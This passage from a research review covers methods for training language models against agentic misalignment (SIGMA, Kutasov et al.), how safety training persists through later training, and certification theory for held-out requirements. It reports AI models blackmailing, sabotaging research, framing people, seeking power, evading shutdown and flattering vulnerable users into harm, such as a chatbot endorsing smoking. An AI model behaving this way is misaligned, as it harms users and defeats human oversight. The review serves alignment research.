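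Kutasov and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training. They measured how often it took the bait in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Extra training | Amount | Misaligned behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| An AI resists them and discusses its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
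| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| An AI advises users about their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The second and third rows show the same decision, so the difference must come from how the AI explains it. The advice in the last row was less like the test than all the other data, because the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma. But it worked as well as 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

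Training on close copies of a test can also hide a problem without solving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test. The model trained on advice did better on a broader assessment than the models trained on copies of the test.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models that gave better answers to open-ended questions about their values also blackmailed less. Questionnaires can therefore predict what agents do, at least among closely related models with similar training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt the broader claim that answers generalise across all scaffolds and situations.

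Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, also worry about models that act unethically or without authorisation in situations that training didn't include. They cite studies from 2024 and 2025 and work that OpenAI published in 2026. When an agent exceeds its authorised scope, possible causes include incomplete supervision, a flawed reward and habits learned on other tasks. Knowing that training didn't include a situation isn't enough to tell these causes apart.

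SIGMA has a model produce its own alignment training from a written specification. The researchers adapted the specification from Claude's constitution and used Qwen 3.6, a model with 27 billion parameters. The process works as follows:

1. The model invents dilemmas in pairs that differ in one important fact, such as whether someone has authorised an action. For each dilemma, it writes a list of things a good answer must do.
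2. It checks that the list is consistent with the specification and that the dilemma is hard enough for it to fail at least one of the pair. If a check fails, it revises the task.
3. It answers each dilemma 16 times with the specification in view, grades the answers, and trains on the best one and the reasoning behind it. In an alternative version, it learns by reinforcement from its own grades.

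This produced 14,274 prompts, all of them single questions in a chat. The researchers then tested the model with several benchmarks, including two in which it acted as an agent over many turns:

| Test | Original model | Trained on its best answers | Trained by reinforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carrying out harmful requests with tools, from 0 to 100 | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| Completing harmless tasks with the same tools, from 0 to 100 | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.9 |
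| Agentic misalignment | 79.1% | 3.8% | 9.0% |
| Seeking power, evading shutdown and similar behaviour | 56.6% | 19.7% | 28.9% |
| Ending on the correct answer after a user objects | 84.2% | 86.3% | 85.9% |

The results are good evidence that training in conversation can improve autonomous behaviour, but the improvement was uneven. Agentic misalignment fell by 95%, while the score for carrying out harmful requests fell by only 35%. One reason may be that an agent facing replacement is in a dilemma much like those in training, while an ordinary harmful request may not look like a dilemma.

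Further experiments tested which parts of SIGMA mattered by removing them. Without the checking and revising, agentic misalignment after reinforcement learning was 20.3% instead of 9.0%. Rewarding the model for following the specification in general, without the list for each dilemma, made it slightly more willing to carry out harmful requests than it was originally. The lists alone reduced harmful requests but did little for agentic misalignment. Simpler methods also worked to some extent. Agentic misalignment was 11.6% when the model trained on answers and reasoning based on the specification, but without SIGMA's carefully built dilemmas.

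In SIGMA, a specification with only the titles of its principles worked less well than the full version, and one that covered only safety made the model worse at harmless tasks. But replacing the explanations of values with detailed rules gave roughly the same results. SIGMA is therefore clearer evidence for giving detailed guidance than for explaining the reasons behind it.

Much of the improvement depended on the model reasoning before it acted. When the researchers turned reasoning off, the rate of agentic misalignment in the model trained on its best answers rose from 3.8% to 38.4%, which was still lower than the original model's 84.0% without reasoning. A company that disables reasoning to save time or money could therefore lose much of the benefit.

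Zhang and colleagues also note that models may recognise alignment tests. Other researchers published the agentic misalignment test in 2025, so the training data of a model from 2026 could have described it. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose pretraining ended before the test was published. The two studies together are more convincing than SIGMA alone, but both rely heavily on the same family of scenarios.

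### After further training

A deployed model often goes through more training, which may reward different things. Kutasov and colleagues trained some versions of a small Claude model on documents about its constitution before reinforcement learning, and these versions stayed better behaved than the others throughout. However, the reinforcement learning tasks were meant to make the model harmless, so they were unlikely to undo the earlier training. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

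According to *ClawSafety* (2026), Plaut found that safety training in agents also persists through later training for helpfulness. This is a harder test because a helpful agent has a reason to do what users ask. But *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on a constitution raised mild misalignment from 1.0% of answers to between 15.0% and 40.5%, though none of the models showed extreme misalignment. The largest increase came when the constitution grounded its rules in values, so adding reasons doesn't always help.

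Eshuijs and colleagues studied what happens when the later reward is partly wrong. They trained 11 models, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, to please simulated users. Half of the users wanted approval for something harmful or one-sided, and the other half were open to better advice. In one example, an aspiring fashion model asks whether to start smoking to stay thin, and the trained chatbot tells her to go for it. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated the first group than the second, then compared the results with the models' sizes:

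| Setting | Correlation between size and harmful exploitation |
| --- | --- |
| A therapy chatbot, with notes about vulnerable users | −0.84 |
| A general chatbot that gives advice about risky behaviour | +0.81 |
| A chatbot that discusses politics | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer in therapy but more harmful in the other two settings. To find out why, the researchers gradually made the advice setting more like therapy. Telling the model it was a therapist removed the link between size and harm. But the correlation came close to the one for therapy only after they also added notes about vulnerable users and removed differences in writing style between the two groups. Larger models seem better both at responding to explicit warnings and at noticing from a user's tone that flattery will work.

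The reversal concerns model size and doesn't show that safety training itself did harm. Eshuijs and colleagues isolated the effect of safety training only in the therapy setting, where they also trained two models with no prior assistant training. These two models exploited vulnerable users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of the same size as these two exploited them very little. Safety training therefore seems to have reduced exploitation by the larger chat models.

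The protection probably comes from the fact that, in reinforcement learning, a model learns only from replies it produces. In these experiments, each model produced about 3,000 replies during training. If a model initially gave a certain harmful reply once in 100 attempts, it would produce about 30 examples for the reward to reinforce. If it gave that reply once in 10,000 attempts, it would have only a 26% chance of producing even one example. Training on replies from another source removes this protection.

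Developers can't easily check how strong the protection is in advance. Three of the Qwen models started with no measurable exploitation, but the smallest, with 4 billion parameters, later showed more exploitation than even smaller models. Most of the seven standard safety benchmarks didn't predict which models would become harmful. A sycophancy test did, but only in the advice setting. Another language model simulated the users in these experiments, and its judgements agreed poorly with a second model's, so real users might reward different behaviour.

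### Testing on held-out requirements

Average performance can conceal failures in rare cases. Suppose a fire alarm rings on one in 10,000 of a robot's delivery rounds, and mishandling it counts as a loss of 1. Robot A has an average loss of 0.010 on ordinary rounds and mishandles half of the alarms. Robot B has an average loss of 0.012 on ordinary rounds and mishandles 1% of the alarms. Over all rounds, A's average loss is still about 0.010 and B's about 0.012, so A looks better. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, describe the same problem in self-driving cars that learn to imitate people. A car can improve its average performance by predicting more exactly how people drift within a wide lane, even as it gets worse at avoiding rare hazards.

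They propose Aligned-PAC learning, which replaces the single average with a large collection of requirements. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard theory of when success on a sample extends to new cases.) Each requirement has a measure of loss ℓ, a range of situations D and a highest acceptable average loss τ. The aim is to find a policy h that minimises

$$P_{(\ell, D, \tau) \sim T}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\ell(h, x)] > \tau \,\Big]$$

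Here T is the population of requirements, and the formula gives the chance that the policy fails a requirement drawn at random from T. Evacuations can now be a separate requirement with their own test cases. Once the robot is fast enough on ordinary rounds, extra speed doesn't make up for blocking a fire exit.

Designers train the robot on some requirements and hold others back for testing. If it also meets the held-out requirements, what it learned extends beyond the criteria it was trained on. Kutasov and colleagues informally applied a similar idea when they evaluated training on advice with a very different test.

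### A certificate for unseen requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how much testing is enough to support a claim about the whole population of requirements. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and designers want to show with 95% confidence that the robot misses at most 1% of requirements by more than 0.1. They can test it on 600 randomly drawn requirements, with 35 new examples of each, or 21,000 examples in total. The test supports the claim only if the robot's average loss is acceptable on all 600 requirements.

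The general formulas are

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\ln 2}{2\gamma^2} \right\rceil, \qquad n = \left\lceil \frac{2 \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil$$

where k is the number of examples per requirement and n is the number of requirements. The margin γ is 0.1, the tolerated share of bad misses ε is 0.01, and δ is 0.05, the highest acceptable chance of passing a robot that should fail. The brackets mean rounding up, which gives k = 35 and n = 600.

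Suppose the robot misses a requirement by more than 0.1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often an average of 35 examples can be off by that much, so the chance that the robot still appears to pass is at most $e^{-2 \times 35 \times 0.01}$, or just under 50%. If the robot misses more than 1% of requirements by this margin, each random test has at least a 0.5% chance of exposing it, and the chance that it passes all 600 tests is less than 5%.

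The probability that a robot with a certificate is good enough isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how likely the robot was to be good before the test. If designers submitted thousands of bad robots, some would pass by luck. For the same reason, designers have to choose the robot before the test. If they retrain it on the requirements it failed, they need new requirements to test it again.

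The test can also reject good robots. Suppose every requirement allows failure on up to 10% of examples, and the robot fails on only 5%. On any given requirement, it has a 10% chance of failing four or more of the 35 examples, so it would almost certainly fail at least one of the 600 requirements and miss the certificate. If it failed on only 1% of examples, it would earn the certificate about 78% of the time. Designers could reject fewer good robots by testing more examples of each requirement.

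The robot's error is the square of the amount by which it misses each requirement, averaged over requirements. The simplest method needs 3,506 new requirements to estimate, to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, how much larger this error is on the whole population than on the training requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a method that needs far fewer when designers need high precision, and they prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

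OpenAI's trait study used 53 independently built evaluations. Even if they had tested a random sample of requirements and always detected a failure when there was one, passing all 53 would have shown with 95% confidence only that the model failed at most about 5.5% of the full set of requirements. But researchers choose evaluations because they are available or seem important, so the results don't support this bound.

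### What the certificate leaves open

A robot could pass while failing the requirement people care about most. Suppose the population contains 1,000 equally likely requirements, one of which is handling evacuations, and the robot always mishandles them. There is a 55% chance that none of the 600 random draws tests an evacuation. Designers can make evacuations more likely to be drawn, but only if they have thought of evacuations and decided how much that requirement matters.

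The certificate depends entirely on the population of requirements, and the theory gives no method for building a good population. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest having an AI agent propose requirements and study failures to find missing ones, but they warn that the agent could share blind spots with the system it tests. SIGMA has a similar weakness, since one model writes the dilemmas, answers them and grades the answers.

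It is also unclear how many requirements a system needs in training before it will do well on the rest. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a training method that repeatedly puts more weight on the requirements the system is failing. They prove that the method eventually satisfies every training requirement, assuming that some policy meets them all by some margin and that each round of training finds a policy that is nearly the best for the current weights. But this guarantee doesn't cover requirements left out of training. Existing theory often can't explain why large neural networks do well even on new examples of a familiar task, and new requirements are a harder case. Designers therefore can't yet calculate in advance how much supervision a system will need, though they can test whether a finished system has learned enough.
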